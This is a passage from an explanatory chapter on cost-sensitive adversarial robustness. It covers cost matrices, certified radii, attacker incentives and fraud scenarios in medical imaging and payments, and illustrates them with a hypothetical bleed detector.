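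An evaluator can't find the worst attack in this setting one scan at a time, because the effect of altering a clear scan depends on what else is in the queue. The practical solution is to simulate the queue. The default strategy of acting on every scan is also impossible if there is time for only 180, so the alternative to the detector is to pick 180 scans at random, which has a net benefit of 0.0095. Flores and colleagues treat such cases as a separate class of problem and show that net benefit and precision rank models in the same order when the number of cases to act on is fixed.

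Attacks also distort how common the condition appears to be. The true prevalence in the example is always 10%, but the detector flags 18% of scans without an attack, 13% under Attack A and 23% under Attack B. Software that recalibrates itself to the share of flagged scans would adjust for a change in prevalence that hadn't occurred. The framework that Flores and colleagues use assumes that prevalence is the same in training and in use. An attacker who submits extra scans instead of altering existing ones breaks that assumption, so the evaluator also has to recalculate the treat-all line.

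A hospital that confirms diagnoses only for flagged patients faces a worse version of the problem. Under Attack A, it would find 40 bleeds in 1,000 scans and might conclude that prevalence was 4%. At that prevalence, treat all would have a net benefit of −0.0105 at the 5% threshold, and the detector, at 0.0353, would look far better. In reality, treat all has a net benefit of 0.0526, and the detector is doing harm. The 60 missed bleeds are absent from the hospital's records, so only a check on unflagged scans, such as the random re-reads, would reveal them.

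## Cost matrices in research on robust classifiers

A yes-or-no bleed detector can make only two kinds of mistake, so one cost ratio is enough to weigh them. A classifier with more labels can make many kinds. Researchers who study robustness record their costs in a cost matrix, a table giving the cost of mistaking each class for each other class. Suppose the detector sorted head scans into "bleed", "tumor" and "clear". A bleed labeled "tumor" would still get a doctor's attention, so it might be as bad as 5 false alarms, while a bleed labeled "clear" is as bad as 19:

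| What the scan shows | Labeled "bleed" | Labeled "tumor" | Labeled "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 0 | 5 | 19 |
| Tumor | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The cost-weighted error is the average, over all scans, of the matrix entry for each scan's true class and predicted label. With two classes, only the two entries for misclassified scans are above zero, and their ratio is called the cost ratio.

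### Robust error and robust cost

Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, combined a cost matrix with certified robustness. They started from an existing certificate for neural networks. For an image $x$ and a wrong class $k$, the certificate gives a lower bound, $J_k(x)$, on the true class's score minus the score for $k$ under any perturbation within the attacker's budget. If $J_k(x)$ is at least zero, no such perturbation can make the network choose $k$ over the true class.

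An image passes their test if the bound is at least zero for every wrong class that has a cost. The cost-sensitive robust error is the share of images that fail, counting only images from classes with at least one costly mistake. This measure treats all costly mistakes alike. To use the actual costs, Zhang and Evans define the robust cost. It adds up the costs of all the mistakes that the certificate can't rule out for an image, then averages the totals over the same $N_s$ images:

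$$\text{robust cost} = \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i}\;\sum_{k \ne y_i} C_{y_i k}\;\mathbf{1}[J_k(x_i) < 0]$$

Here $C_{y_i k}$ is the cost of mistaking the true class $y_i$ for $k$. During training, they add a penalty to the usual classification loss. For an image of class $y$, the penalty is proportional to

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{k \ne y} C_{yk}\,e^{-J_k(x)}\Big).$$

Mistakes with zero cost drop out of the sum, so training does nothing to prevent them. Multiplying a cost by ten has the same effect as lowering the bound by 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. Higher costs therefore lead to a wider safety margin, but unlike the robust cost, the penalty doesn't grow in proportion to them.

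Zhang and Evans tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and let the attacker change each pixel by up to a fifth of its range. A network trained for overall robustness was much weaker against some mistakes than others. The certificate failed to rule out a 1 becoming a 9 for 0.26% of the 1s, but it failed to rule out a 9 becoming a 4 for about 10% of the 9s. Training against chosen mistakes lowered the cost-sensitive robust error in every case they tried, including these:

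| Costly mistakes | Trained for overall robustness | Trained with the cost matrix |
|---|---|---|
| A 4 read as a 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| Any other digit read as a 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| An 8 read as any other digit | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| An even digit read as any other digit | 13.13% | 9.44% |

For the 4s, the number of unprotected images fell from 99 to 10 out of 982. The four networks in the right-hand column misread between 2.8% and 3.4% of unaltered digits, no more than the original network's 3.39%. The improvement was smallest for the even digits, where half of all possible mistakes were costly, so fewer could be ignored in training.

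Another experiment modeled check forgery, in which an attacker changes small digits into larger ones. The cost was the square of the difference, so reading a 1 as a 4 had a cost of 9. Robust cost fell from 2.245 to 0.947. Both figures may be about a tenth too low, because the paper lists all 10,000 test images as relevant even though a 9 can't be changed into a larger digit.

An attacker cannot necessarily fool the network on an image that lacks a guarantee, so part of the improvement may come from tighter bounds. The method also worked only for small networks. On CIFAR-10, the network trained to protect dogs still had no guarantee for 28.9% of dog images at a perturbation budget of 2/255.

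### A certified radius for costly mistakes

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to larger networks in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*. Randomized smoothing, which works with any classifier, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and outputs the most common label. The noise swamps a small perturbation, so the perturbation can shift the vote only a little. If the winning label has a large enough lead, it is guaranteed to stay the winner under any small perturbation.

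Suppose a scan shows a bleed, and 70% of the noisy copies come out as "bleed", 25% as "tumor" and 5% as "clear". The standard certified radius is the size of perturbation below which the winner can't change:

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{winner}}) - \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{runner-up}})\Big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The size of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is 0.25 × (0.52 + 0.67), or about 0.30.

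The radius of 0.30 is set by the risk that "tumor" will overtake "bleed". If the hospital cares only about bleeds labeled "clear", the relevant rival is "clear", with 5% of the votes. Xin and colleagues define the cost-sensitive certified radius by the same formula, but replace the runner-up with the strongest rival that has a cost. In this example, that radius is 0.25 × (0.52 + 1.64), or about 0.54. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 might get the scan labeled "tumor" but could not get it labeled "clear".

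For a correctly classified image, the cost-sensitive radius is never smaller than the standard one. Both formulas use the same vote share for the winning class, and the strongest costly rival can't have more votes than the strongest rival overall, so the amount subtracted is the same or smaller. The two radii are equal when the runner-up is a costly mistake, which is always true if every mistake has a cost. With two classes there is only one rival, so the cost-sensitive radius gives no advantage.

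In practice, nobody knows the exact vote shares, so the program estimates them from a sample, using a cautiously low figure for the winner and a cautiously high one for the rival. It also calculates the standard radius and reports the larger of the two radii. Either radius could be wrong by chance, so choosing the larger one raises the risk of a false guarantee slightly above the nominal level.

Xin and colleagues also propose a training method, Margin-CS, that aims to widen these radii and gives extra weight to costly mistakes. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.5, the best of four standard training methods certified 27.3% of cats against every mistake, and Margin-CS certified 54.8%. Most of that gain doesn't require the new method, since giving cats more weight in one of the standard methods raised its figure from 27.1% to 53.5%. Margin-CS had a clearer advantage when the only costly mistake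 was labeling a cat "dog". It certified 92.4% of cats, compared with 80.4% for the best reweighted method.

### Costs that can't all occur

Both papers calculate robust cost by adding up the costs of every mistake the attacker might cause, even though an input gets only one label. If the budget in the example were 0.6, the certificate could rule out neither "tumor" nor "clear" for the scan with a bleed. Its robust cost would be 5 + 19 = 24, although the worst possible outcome costs 19. The gap grows with the number of classes. In the check-forging experiment, a 0 that might be classified as any other digit adds 285 to the total, while the most expensive single mistake costs 81.

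Taking the maximum cost instead of the sum can change which model looks better. Suppose an attacker can make model X label 50 of 100 bleeds as either "tumor" or "clear", and can make model Y label 60 of 100 bleeds as "clear" but none as "tumor".

| | Bleeds the attacker could hide | Average cost, summed | Average cost, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50 | 12.0 | 9.5 |
| Model Y | 60 | 11.4 | 11.4 |

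The sum favors model Y, even though an attacker could get ten more bleeds labeled "clear" with Y than with model X. The maximum favors X and matches worst-case net benefit, which assumes the attacker picks the most harmful output available for each scan. The sum is a valid upper limit on the harm but a poor estimate of it. Zhang and Evans argue that an image should count for more if an attacker can push it into more of the costly classes. That weighting is a reasonable description of how exposed the image is.

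A further problem with Xin and colleagues' definition is that it sets every radius to zero when the classifier is wrong without an attack. A bleed that the tool already labels "tumor" would therefore count as 24, even if no permitted perturbation could get it labeled "clear". Some of their published robust costs also don't fit the definition. When one mistake has a cost of 1 and all others have a cost of 0, the robust cost should equal the share of images without a guarantee. One method certified 50.4% of cats against being labeled "dog", which implies a robust cost of 0.496, but the paper gives 0.18. The certified percentages are a safer basis for comparing methods on those photographs.

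### Skin lesions at 10 to 1

The medical test in the same paper used HAM10k, a collection of 10,015 images of pigmented skin lesions. Xin and colleagues sorted them into malignant and benign, and counted a missed cancer as 10 times as bad as a false alarm. Across the eight training methods they compared, accuracy varied only from 80.5% to 83.2%, but the share of malignant lesions caught ranged from 0.8% to 41.3%. Certified cost-sensitive robustness, which here appears to cover only malignant lesions, ranged from 0.79% to 34.4%.

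About one lesion in six was malignant, judging from the class counts. That is enough to work out how two programs that ignore the image would score, and the last two rows of this table add them to four of the eight methods:

| Method | Accuracy | Malignant lesions caught | Certified cost-sensitive robustness | Robust cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothMix | 83.1% | 0.8% | 0.79% | 1.66 |
| Gaussian | 82.9% | 15.0% | 11.8% | 1.56 |
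| MACER | 82.7% | 25.0% | 21.1% | 1.41 |
| Margin-CS | 83.2% | 41.3% | 34.4% | 1.17 |
| Call every lesion benign | about 83% | 0% | 0% | about 1.67 |
| Call every lesion malignant | about 17% | 100% | 100% | about 0.83 |

SmoothMix is almost indistinguishable from a program that calls every lesion benign, which is visible in the cost-weighted figures but not in accuracy. Margin-CS is clearly the best of the eight, but it misses 59% of malignant lesions even without an attack.

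The "treat all" strategy in the last row costs less than all eight methods. At a cost ratio of 10 to 1, the threshold probability is 1/11, or about 9%. Far more than 9% of these lesions are malignant, so "treat all" is the default strategy to compare against. Its cost of 0.83 per lesion is well below the 1.17 for Margin-CS under attack. Margin-CS also does worse than "treat all" on unaltered images, where its published recall and precision imply a cost of about 1.0 per lesion. It would do better there only if a missed cancer were less than about 8 times as bad as a false alarm.

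The decision rule is part of the problem. A smoothed classifier outputs the label that gets the most votes, so it calls a lesion malignant only if more than half of the noisy copies are classified as malignant, even though a 10-to-1 cost ratio justifies acting on much weaker evidence. Xin and colleagues used the costs in training and scoring, but not in choosing the label.

### Zeros, ones and invented costs

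Many of the experiments in both papers use matrices that contain only zeros and ones, which spares researchers from deciding how much worse one mistake is than another. These matrices also make the score easy to game. If a missed bleed counts as 1 and a false alarm as 0, a tool that flags every scan has a cost-sensitive robust error of zero. Both papers guard against this by also reporting overall accuracy, but they give readers no way to weigh one measure against the other.

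A zero in the cost matrix also allows training to leave the network vulnerable to the corresponding mistake. This is reasonable if the mistake is harmless. But if someone enters a zero because the harm seems small or hard to estimate, that mistake may be the easiest one for an attacker to cause.

Matrices with graded costs avoid these problems only if the costs reflect real consequences. Zhang and Evans acknowledge that MNIST and CIFAR-10 are toy datasets with no obvious costs, so they designed tasks to represent different kinds of matrix. Their check-forging task shows how arbitrary the choice of costs can be. Turning a 0 into a 9 on a check changes the amount by nine times as much as turning it into a 1, so it would cost nine times as much under a proportional rule, but it costs 81 times as much under the squared rule. Both rules describe the forger's gain, which may differ from the victim's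 loss. Such tests can show that a training method reduces cost as defined by a given matrix, but not that it would reduce harm in a hospital, where the costs would be different and people would disagree about them.

The size of a cost matrix is also a practical obstacle. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 999,000 possible mistakes, too many for a panel of experts to rate one by one. In *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019) reduced the matrix to four numbers by sorting the classes into a sensitive group and an insensitive group. A hospital could similarly group diagnoses by how urgently they need treatment.

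### Attacks on classifiers that already decide by cost

A classifier can use a cost matrix without special training. It estimates the probability of each class, calculates the expected cost of each possible label, and picks the label with the lowest expected cost. For two classes, this is the threshold rule.

Hartnett and his coauthors, all at the RAND Corporation, attacked classifiers that decide this way. They tested an adversarially trained network on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They randomly assigned 100 classes to a sensitive group and the other 900 to an insensitive one. Labeling a sensitive image as insensitive cost 200, and the reverse cost 5. Confusing two sensitive classes cost 2, and confusing two insensitive ones cost 1. They describe these costs as mostly arbitrary.

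Two of their attacks pushed each image towards a particular wrong label, either a random one or one chosen for its high cost. Their new "maxi-min" attack maximizes the lowest expected cost among the classifier's options. On the bleed detector, this attack would move every score towards 5%, where flagging a scan and leaving it alone have the same expected cost.

| Attack | Accuracy, most likely label | Cost, most likely label | Accuracy, cheapest label | Cost, cheapest label |
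|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 6.47 | 61.2% | 2.38 |
| Random target | 57.0% | 8.44 | 41.4% | 2.94 |
| Expensive target | 56.9% | 8.45 | 41.0% | 2.98 |
| Maxi-min | 60.1% | 13.94 | 49.2% | 3.50 |

Under both decision rules, the maxi-min attack lowers accuracy the least of the three attacks but raises cost the most, so ranking them by accuracy would make the most harmful attack by cost appear the mildest. The table also strongly supports choosing labels by cost. A classifier that picks the label with the lowest expected cost has a lower average cost under the worst of these attacks (3.50) than the same network has when it picks the most likely label with no attack (6.47).

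A default strategy of giving every image the same sensitive label would have an average cost of about 4.70. The network that picks the most likely label does worse than this default even without an attack, while the one that picks the label with the lowest expected cost does better than the default under all three attacks.

These attacks were fairly weak because each had only ten steps. When Hartnett and colleagues allowed more steps, all the attacks did more damage. The maxi-min attack became less effective relative to the others against the classifier that decides by cost, but remained far more damaging against the most-likely-label rule. An attacker who first recalibrated a copy of the network raised the cost from 3.50 to 4.16, but a defender who also recalibrated brought it down to 3.39. The attacker in these experiments knew the cost matrix, which a hospital might keep private.

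### Guarantees for one sensitive class

In some settings, the attacker wants only one kind of mistake. A spammer tries to get spam past the filter and has no reason to make an ordinary email look like spam. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) presents a network that gives robustness guarantees for only one sensitive class, such as spam or malware.

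Their design relies on convex functions, which curve upwards like a bowl. A convex function never drops below a straight line (or flat plane) that touches it at one point. The network's score is a convex function of a set of features, and a positive score means the sensitive class. From any input, the score can therefore fall no faster than the slope at that point allows. Dividing the score by the slope gives a distance within which it must stay positive:

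$$r(x) = \frac{\text{score at } x}{L \times \text{size of the slope at } x}$$

The constant $L$ limits how fast the features can change with the input. If the score is 2, the slope is 4 and $L$ is 1, no perturbation smaller than 0.5 can hide the input. The argument doesn't rule out an attacker causing false alarms, because a convex function can rise much faster than its slope at one point suggests.

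On a set of malware files, the calculation took 0.003 seconds per file, compared with about 112 seconds for randomized smoothing. For perturbations measured by the total change across all pixels, the guarantees were at least as good as those of rival methods. For two other common measures of size, they were comparable but not the best. The malware guarantee covers a certain number of altered bytes, and Pfrommer and colleagues call it mainly illustrative because reordering unrelated instructions can change many bytes without changing what the program does.

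Raising every score by the same amount enlarges the guarantees for the sensitive class and increases false alarms. In the extreme case, the network puts everything in the sensitive class, with an unlimited guarantee and no accuracy on the other class. To compare methods, Pfrommer and colleagues set the cut-off where accuracy was equal on both classes. A hospital would have no reason to choose that point, but their full results cover every cut-off, which is what a decision curve needs. If an attacker only wants to hide bleeds, false alarms stay at their normal level, and the certified worst-case net benefit is

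$$NB \ge \frac{\text{bleeds certified at this budget}}{N} - \frac{\text{usual false alarms}}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For example, if a network were guaranteed to detect 70 of the 100 bleeds and raised 90 false alarms, its net benefit at a 5% threshold would be at least 0.070 − 0.090/19 = 0.0653. Treating every scan as a bleed gives 0.0526, so the tool would be worth using even under attack by any attacker of this kind. With only 57 guaranteed detections, the guaranteed net benefit would fall just below 0.0526, and the certificate would no longer show whether the tool was worth using.

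### Uneven effects of adversarial training

Most defended models were developed without a cost matrix. Their developers used ordinary adversarial training, which aims to raise average robustness and can leave some classes much weaker than others. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports that CIFAR-10 networks trained without adversarial training had small differences in error between classes, and that an attack at 8/255 defeated them completely. After adversarial training, the error on cars was 6.1% for unaltered images and 34.3% under attack. Compared with cars and ships, cats and dogs had a much larger rise in error on unaltered images and a smaller gain in robustness.

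*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found accuracy gaps between classes across many datasets and network designs, and attributed them at least partly to classes that look alike. Giving weak classes more weight in training narrowed the gaps but lowered overall accuracy or robustness. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) distinguishes between how easily an attack moves images out of each class and which class they tend to land in. A cost matrix needs both, because the harm depends on the true class and on the label that replaces it. The paper's method evens out both tendencies and raised accuracy on the worst class by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with other methods.

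Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, calculated a certified robustness score for each class in 22 defended models. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and dogs in the other four. The paper concludes that more robust models tend to treat classes less equally. This conclusion depends on measuring inequality by the difference between the best and worst class, which tends to grow when all the scores grow. The paper's other measure, a Gini coefficient that divides by the average score, gives the opposite result. It is 0.105 for the CIFAR-10 model with the highest average score, and 0.327 for a model with less than a quarter of that score. The first model also protected its weakest class better, with a score of 0.335 against 0.024.

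Two of the five ImageNet models had a class with a certified robustness of zero. An image scores zero whenever the model misclassifies it without an attack, so a class average of zero means that the model was already failing on almost every image of that class. A hospital would want to know about these errors before considering attacks.

Equal robustness across classes and low harm are different goals. Narrowing the gap between classes may help patients if a model protects harmless findings better than bleeds, but could hurt them if it protects bleeds better. Shah and colleagues propose a minimum score that every class must reach, and a hospital could set that minimum higher for the classes where mistakes do the most harm.

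### The lowest cost any classifier could reach

Some harm under attack is unavoidable. If a scan with a bleed and a clear scan are similar enough, an attacker can alter both until they are identical, and any classifier must be wrong about one of them. Researchers have used this fact to calculate a lower bound on adversarial error that applies to every possible classifier. Until recently, the exact bounds covered only the number of errors.

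The costs assigned to errors can change which classifier is best. For example, an attacker might be able to make one scan with a bleed identical to any of ten clear scans. A classifier must then let the attacker either hide the bleed or cause ten false alarms. Missing the bleed gives higher robust accuracy because it is one error instead of ten. But if a missed bleed is as harmful as 19 false alarms, the ten false alarms do about half as much harm.

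*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the exact bounds to a broad family of losses. Its main theorem requires the loss to be a convex function of the predicted probabilities. The expected cost under a cost matrix meets this requirement because it is a weighted sum of those probabilities, although the paper works through other losses instead, including the cross-entropy loss used to train most networks. A second theorem, which describes the problem from the attacker's side, covers only losses that depend only on the probability of the true class, so it would not apply to the head-scan matrix, which assigns different costs to the mistakes "tumor" and "clear".

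The experiments were small. One used 60 artificial points in three classes, and another used 200 MNIST images of four digits. Calculating a similar lower bound on cost for medical images would help a hospital interpret a poor result under attack. If a detector's cost is close to the bound, a better defence can't help much, and the hospital would have to limit what an attacker can alter. If the cost is far above the bound, a better model may be possible.

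## The attacker's gain and the victim's loss

A cost matrix records how bad each mistake would be, but not whether anyone has a reason to cause it. In the head-scan matrix, the worst mistake is labeling a bleed "clear". But a clinic that earns money from follow-up examinations would profit from the opposite mistake, labeling a clear scan "bleed". The most harmful attack may therefore not be the most likely one.

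### Three meanings of cost

Researchers use "cost" for the harm an error does to the person affected, the attacker's gain from it, and what the attacker spends to cause it. Harm, gain and expense are clearer names. An attack that causes a missed bleed might kill the patient, earn the attacker nothing and take an afternoon's work.

Papers on cost matrices tend to conflate the victim's harm with the attacker's gain. Zhang and Evans define a matrix entry as "potential harm to model deployer", but introduce the idea by arguing that only some mistakes have value for an attacker. Their definition also leaves out harm to anyone other than the deployer, such as a patient whose loss from a missed bleed is far greater than the hospital's. Xin and colleagues also start from potential harm, but then take a zero to mean that an attacker has no significant incentive to cause that mistake.

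Confusing the attacker's gain with the victim's loss can leave a serious mistake undefended, because a mistake entered as zero in the table gets no defense. A hospital that expected only billing fraud might enter zero for bleeds labeled "clear", since no fraudster would want that mistake, even though it is the deadliest in the table. The confusion does less damage in bank fraud, where the thief's gain is roughly the bank's loss.

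Some queries can also hurt an attacker more than others. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) considers an attacker who tests altered images against a social network's filter for explicit content. On X, an account can post 2,400 times a day but faces suspension after about 5 to 10 violations, so a flagged image does the attacker far more harm than an unflagged one. The "cost asymmetry" in the paper's subtitle refers to this difference between queries, not to missed cases being worse than false alarms.

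### Spammers and filters

The first formal treatment kept all three quantities apart. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with its own payoffs:

| | Spammer's payoff | Filter's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Spam gets through | 20 | −1 |
| Filter blocks spam | 0 | 1 |
| Filter blocks a real email | 0 | −10, −100 or −1,000 |
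| Real email gets through | 0 | 1 |

Every change to an email also reduces the spammer's gain. In the simplest version, each added word deducts 1, so disguising an email is worthwhile only if it takes fewer than about 20 words. The spammer looks for the set of changes that gets the email through with the smallest total deduction, and gives up if that total exceeds the original gain.

Blocking a real email instead of delivering it lowers the filter's payoff by at least 11 points, while letting spam through lowers it by 2. The spammer gains nothing from the most harmful error, and the game doesn't allow the spammer to alter real emails. A worst-case test of the filter would therefore concentrate on an attack that this spammer would never make.

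Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 481 spam messages and 2,412 real ones from a linguistics mailing list. With the mildest penalty for blocking real email, an ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages before any tampering and all 481 when the spammer could add words. They then built a filter that works out which spam messages the spammer could have disguised to look like each incoming email, and raises the probability of spam accordingly. Against added words, this filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no real emails. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

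These results assume that each side knows the other's payoffs and that the spammer knows exactly how the original filter works. Dalvi and colleagues concede that full knowledge is unlikely in practice. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call the assumption about the attacker unrealistic and study how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to evade it.

When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds, the filter's average payoff kept alternating between two values. Spammers added innocent-looking words until those words became a sign of spam, then dropped them, and the words began to look innocent again.

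### Budgets based on profit

Most later work on adversarial examples replaced the attacker's expense with a limit on how different the altered input may look. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that such a limit makes little sense for tabular data, such as bank records. A fraud detector's inputs might include the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. Nobody can say whether changing "Android" to "iPhone" is imperceptible, and it wouldn't matter to a fraudster, who cares how much the change costs and whether the payment is worth $200 or $2,000.

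Their simpler attacker has a fixed amount to spend on each case. A second attacker looks at profit, which they call utility. If $g(x)$ is the gain from case $x$ and $c(x, x')$ is the expense of changing it to $x'$, this attacker goes ahead only if the profit reaches some margin $\tau$:

$$g(x) - c(x, x') \ge \tau \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c(x, x') \le g(x) - \tau$$

The right-hand side is a perturbation budget in dollars that varies by case. In the card-fraud experiment, disguising the device costs $0.10, a new email domain costs $0.20, and a different type of payment card costs about $20 on a darknet market. An attacker with a fixed budget of $10 can never change the card. An attacker who only wants to break even would pay $20.30 to change all three on a $200 payment, but wouldn't buy a card for a $15 payment. An attacker who insists on a profit of $500 would ignore the $200 payment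 and spend up to $1,500 on a $2,000 payment.

To find an attack, their program tries every possible change to a single feature and keeps the one that moves the model's score furthest per dollar. It repeats this until the model gives the wrong answer or the budget runs out. The attacks it found cost 1.8 times as much as the cheapest possible attack on average, though the median attack was as cheap as possible.

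This search is too slow for adversarial training, which needs thousands of attacks. Kireev and colleagues therefore let categories blend during training, so that a card can be partly one type and partly another. A blended change never costs more than the real one, so the resulting set includes every attack the attacker could afford, along with some that nobody could carry out. They search this set with projected gradient descent. To defend against the profit-seeking attacker, they give each case its own budget, so the model learns to resist costlier changes to large payments than to small ones.

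Without a defence, attacks on a dataset of about 600,000 card payments brought an average profit of $10 to $125, depending on the type of model. Nearly every attack succeeded against the most profitable target, a neural network. On 300,000 home-loan applications, the average profit was $400,000 to $600,000, counting the whole loan as gain and assuming the borrower would repay none of it.

A defence is useful only if it works better than ignoring every feature that the attacker can change. Ignoring those features lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5% on the card payments, but only from 77.5% to 77.3% on a third dataset, of Twitter bots, which left hardly any room for a better defence. On the card payments, training against a fixed budget of $30 reduced accuracy so much that ignoring the features was better. This is unsurprising, because $30 is enough to change all three features.

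Profit-based training protected better than fixed-budget training against profit-seeking attackers at the same accuracy, and about as well against attackers with a fixed budget. On the loan data, a version trained to stop only attacks worth at least $1 million reduced the attacker's success rate by 40% with no loss of accuracy. Fixed-budget training sometimes increased the attacker's profit on the same data.

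That last result may look worse than it is. Kireev and colleagues define profit as an average over successful attacks, which rises if a defence stops only the less profitable ones. For example, if a $100 fraud and a $1,000 fraud both succeed, the average is $550. If the defence blocks the smaller one, the average rises to $1,000, even though the total falls from $1,100 to $1,000. Dividing total profit by the number of attempted attacks would avoid this problem.

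The defender also has to guess the attacker's goals, gains and expenses, which Kireev and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. Underestimating the expenses is safer than overestimating them, because a model that withstands an attacker with low expenses also withstands one with higher expenses. But when they let the attacker change the size of the payment as well, stricter training no longer reliably gave stronger protection.

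### Motives in health care

Reducing a card thief's profit also reduces the bank's loss. In medicine, the attacker's gain and the victim's harm are much less closely linked. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical insurer that pays for the removal of a mole only if a classifier calls it malignant. A dishonest dermatologist would alter images of harmless moles to get false positives. In the paper's demonstration, an invisible change took a classifier from over 99% confidence that a mole was benign to 100% confidence that it was malignant.

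Ordinary billing fraud gives some idea of the money involved. An American anti-fraud association estimates that fraudulent claims make up 3% to 10% of health spending, according to *From expansion to intelligent governance*. Some providers already adjust their records to suit automated claims checks, and some do so without lying. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors treating obese patients to bill for the specific diseases that make up "metabolic syndrome" rather than for the syndrome itself, which insurers tend to reject when it is combined with obesity.

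Fraud of this kind can do serious physical harm. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, cite a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. A false positive caused by a fraudster can lead to needless surgery, so the relative harm of false positives and false negatives for the same diagnosis can depend on who is attacking.

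Other people with money at stake would want the system to miss cases. The 2018 paper describes an insurer that must cover eye surgery for anyone whom an AI system diagnoses with diabetic retinopathy. The insurer could alter images of mild cases to reduce the number of operations it pays for. A company testing a cancer drug could alter the scans taken after treatment to make tumors appear to have shrunk. In the 2019 paper, a doctor who is sure a patient needs an opioid prescription words the patient's record so that an insurer's software won't block it, an attack that helps the patient if the doctor is right.

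A saboteur who wants to hurt patients would hide the most dangerous bleeds. Someone who wants to disrupt a hospital could flood it with false alarms, which also leads to missed bleeds once radiologists run out of time. Both this attack and the billing fraud alter clear scans, but a fraudster has to alter few enough to escape notice.

The standard definition of an attack does not capture these differences. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists misdiagnosis, insurance fraud and a loss of public confidence as possible consequences, but defines the attacker's goal with a single formula that maximizes the model's error within the perturbation budget.

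For the bleed detector, suppose an insurer pays a clinic $400 for a follow-up examination each time the tool flags a scan, and that altering a scan costs $20. The dollar amounts are invented, and a missed bleed again counts as 19 false alarms. Attack A hides 50 bleeds and Attack B makes the tool flag 50 clear scans:

| | Profit if the clinic attacks | Profit if the insurer attacks | Added harm, in false alarms |
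|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | −$21,000 | $19,000 | 950 |
| Attack B | $19,000 | −$21,000 | 50 |

The clinic would choose Attack B, which does about a twentieth of the harm of Attack A. The insurer appears to profit from Attack A, but the table leaves out the insurer's cost of later treating patients whose bleeds were missed. If that cost averaged more than $380 per patient, hiding bleeds would lose the insurer money too, and only an attacker with a motive other than money would choose Attack A.

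### Expected harm and worst-case harm

One way to take motives into account is to multiply the harm of an attack by the probability that it happens:

$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}) \times \text{harm}$$

Suppose that in a given year there is a 2% chance that someone attempts Attack A and a 60% chance that someone attempts Attack B, and that either attempt has a 50% chance of success. The expected harm is 0.02 × 0.5 × 950 = 9.5 for Attack A and 0.6 × 0.5 × 50 = 15 for Attack B. Attack B is the bigger problem on these figures, although a worst-case evaluation would consider only Attack A.

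But if the chance of Attack A were 5% instead of 2%, its expected harm would be about 24 and the order would reverse. Nobody knows such probabilities well enough to tell 2% from 5%. Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2019 that no one had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because an attacker who alters borderline images, on which experts already disagree, would be very hard to catch.

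The probability of an attempt also depends on the defence. If each altered scan costs the clinic $20 and each success brings in $400, the fraud is profitable when more than 5% of attempts succeed. A defence that lowered the success rate from 90% to 10% would make each attempt far less harmful, but the clinic would still earn an average of $20 per scan and might alter more scans to make up for the lost profit. Lowering the rate to 4% would make the fraud unprofitable. Attackers can also change their methods. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper with almost the same title as the spam study, describes how fraudsters may switch to smaller, more frequent payments when they learn that large ones attract attention. An estimate of expected harm based on last year's attacks could therefore be badly wrong as soon as the defence changes.

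Worst-case reporting requires none of these estimates. If a certificate guarantees that no perturbation within the budget can hide more than 20 bleeds, that limit holds against both fraudsters and saboteurs, however many there are.

Its weakness is that attackers may never attempt the worst case. Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, considers it unlikely that people will use adversarial attacks to hurt patients, and notes that few seem to have wanted to hack pacemakers although the methods had existed for more than a decade. Adversarial attacks are also nowhere near the top of his concerns about machine learning in medicine. Defences often make a model less accurate on ordinary scans, so patients could receive less accurate readings every day to guard against an attack that never happens.

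Worst-case figures also don't account for deterrence. Finlayson and colleagues suggest storing a digital fingerprint of each image when the scanner takes it, so that investigators can later check for tampering. If this gave each altered scan a 1% chance of leading to a $50,000 fine, the expected fine of $500 would exceed the clinic's profit of $380 per scan, and the fraud would no longer pay. The detector's robust accuracy and worst-case net benefit would not change. The fingerprints wouldn't stop a saboteur who didn't care about fines unless the hospital checked them before running the detector.

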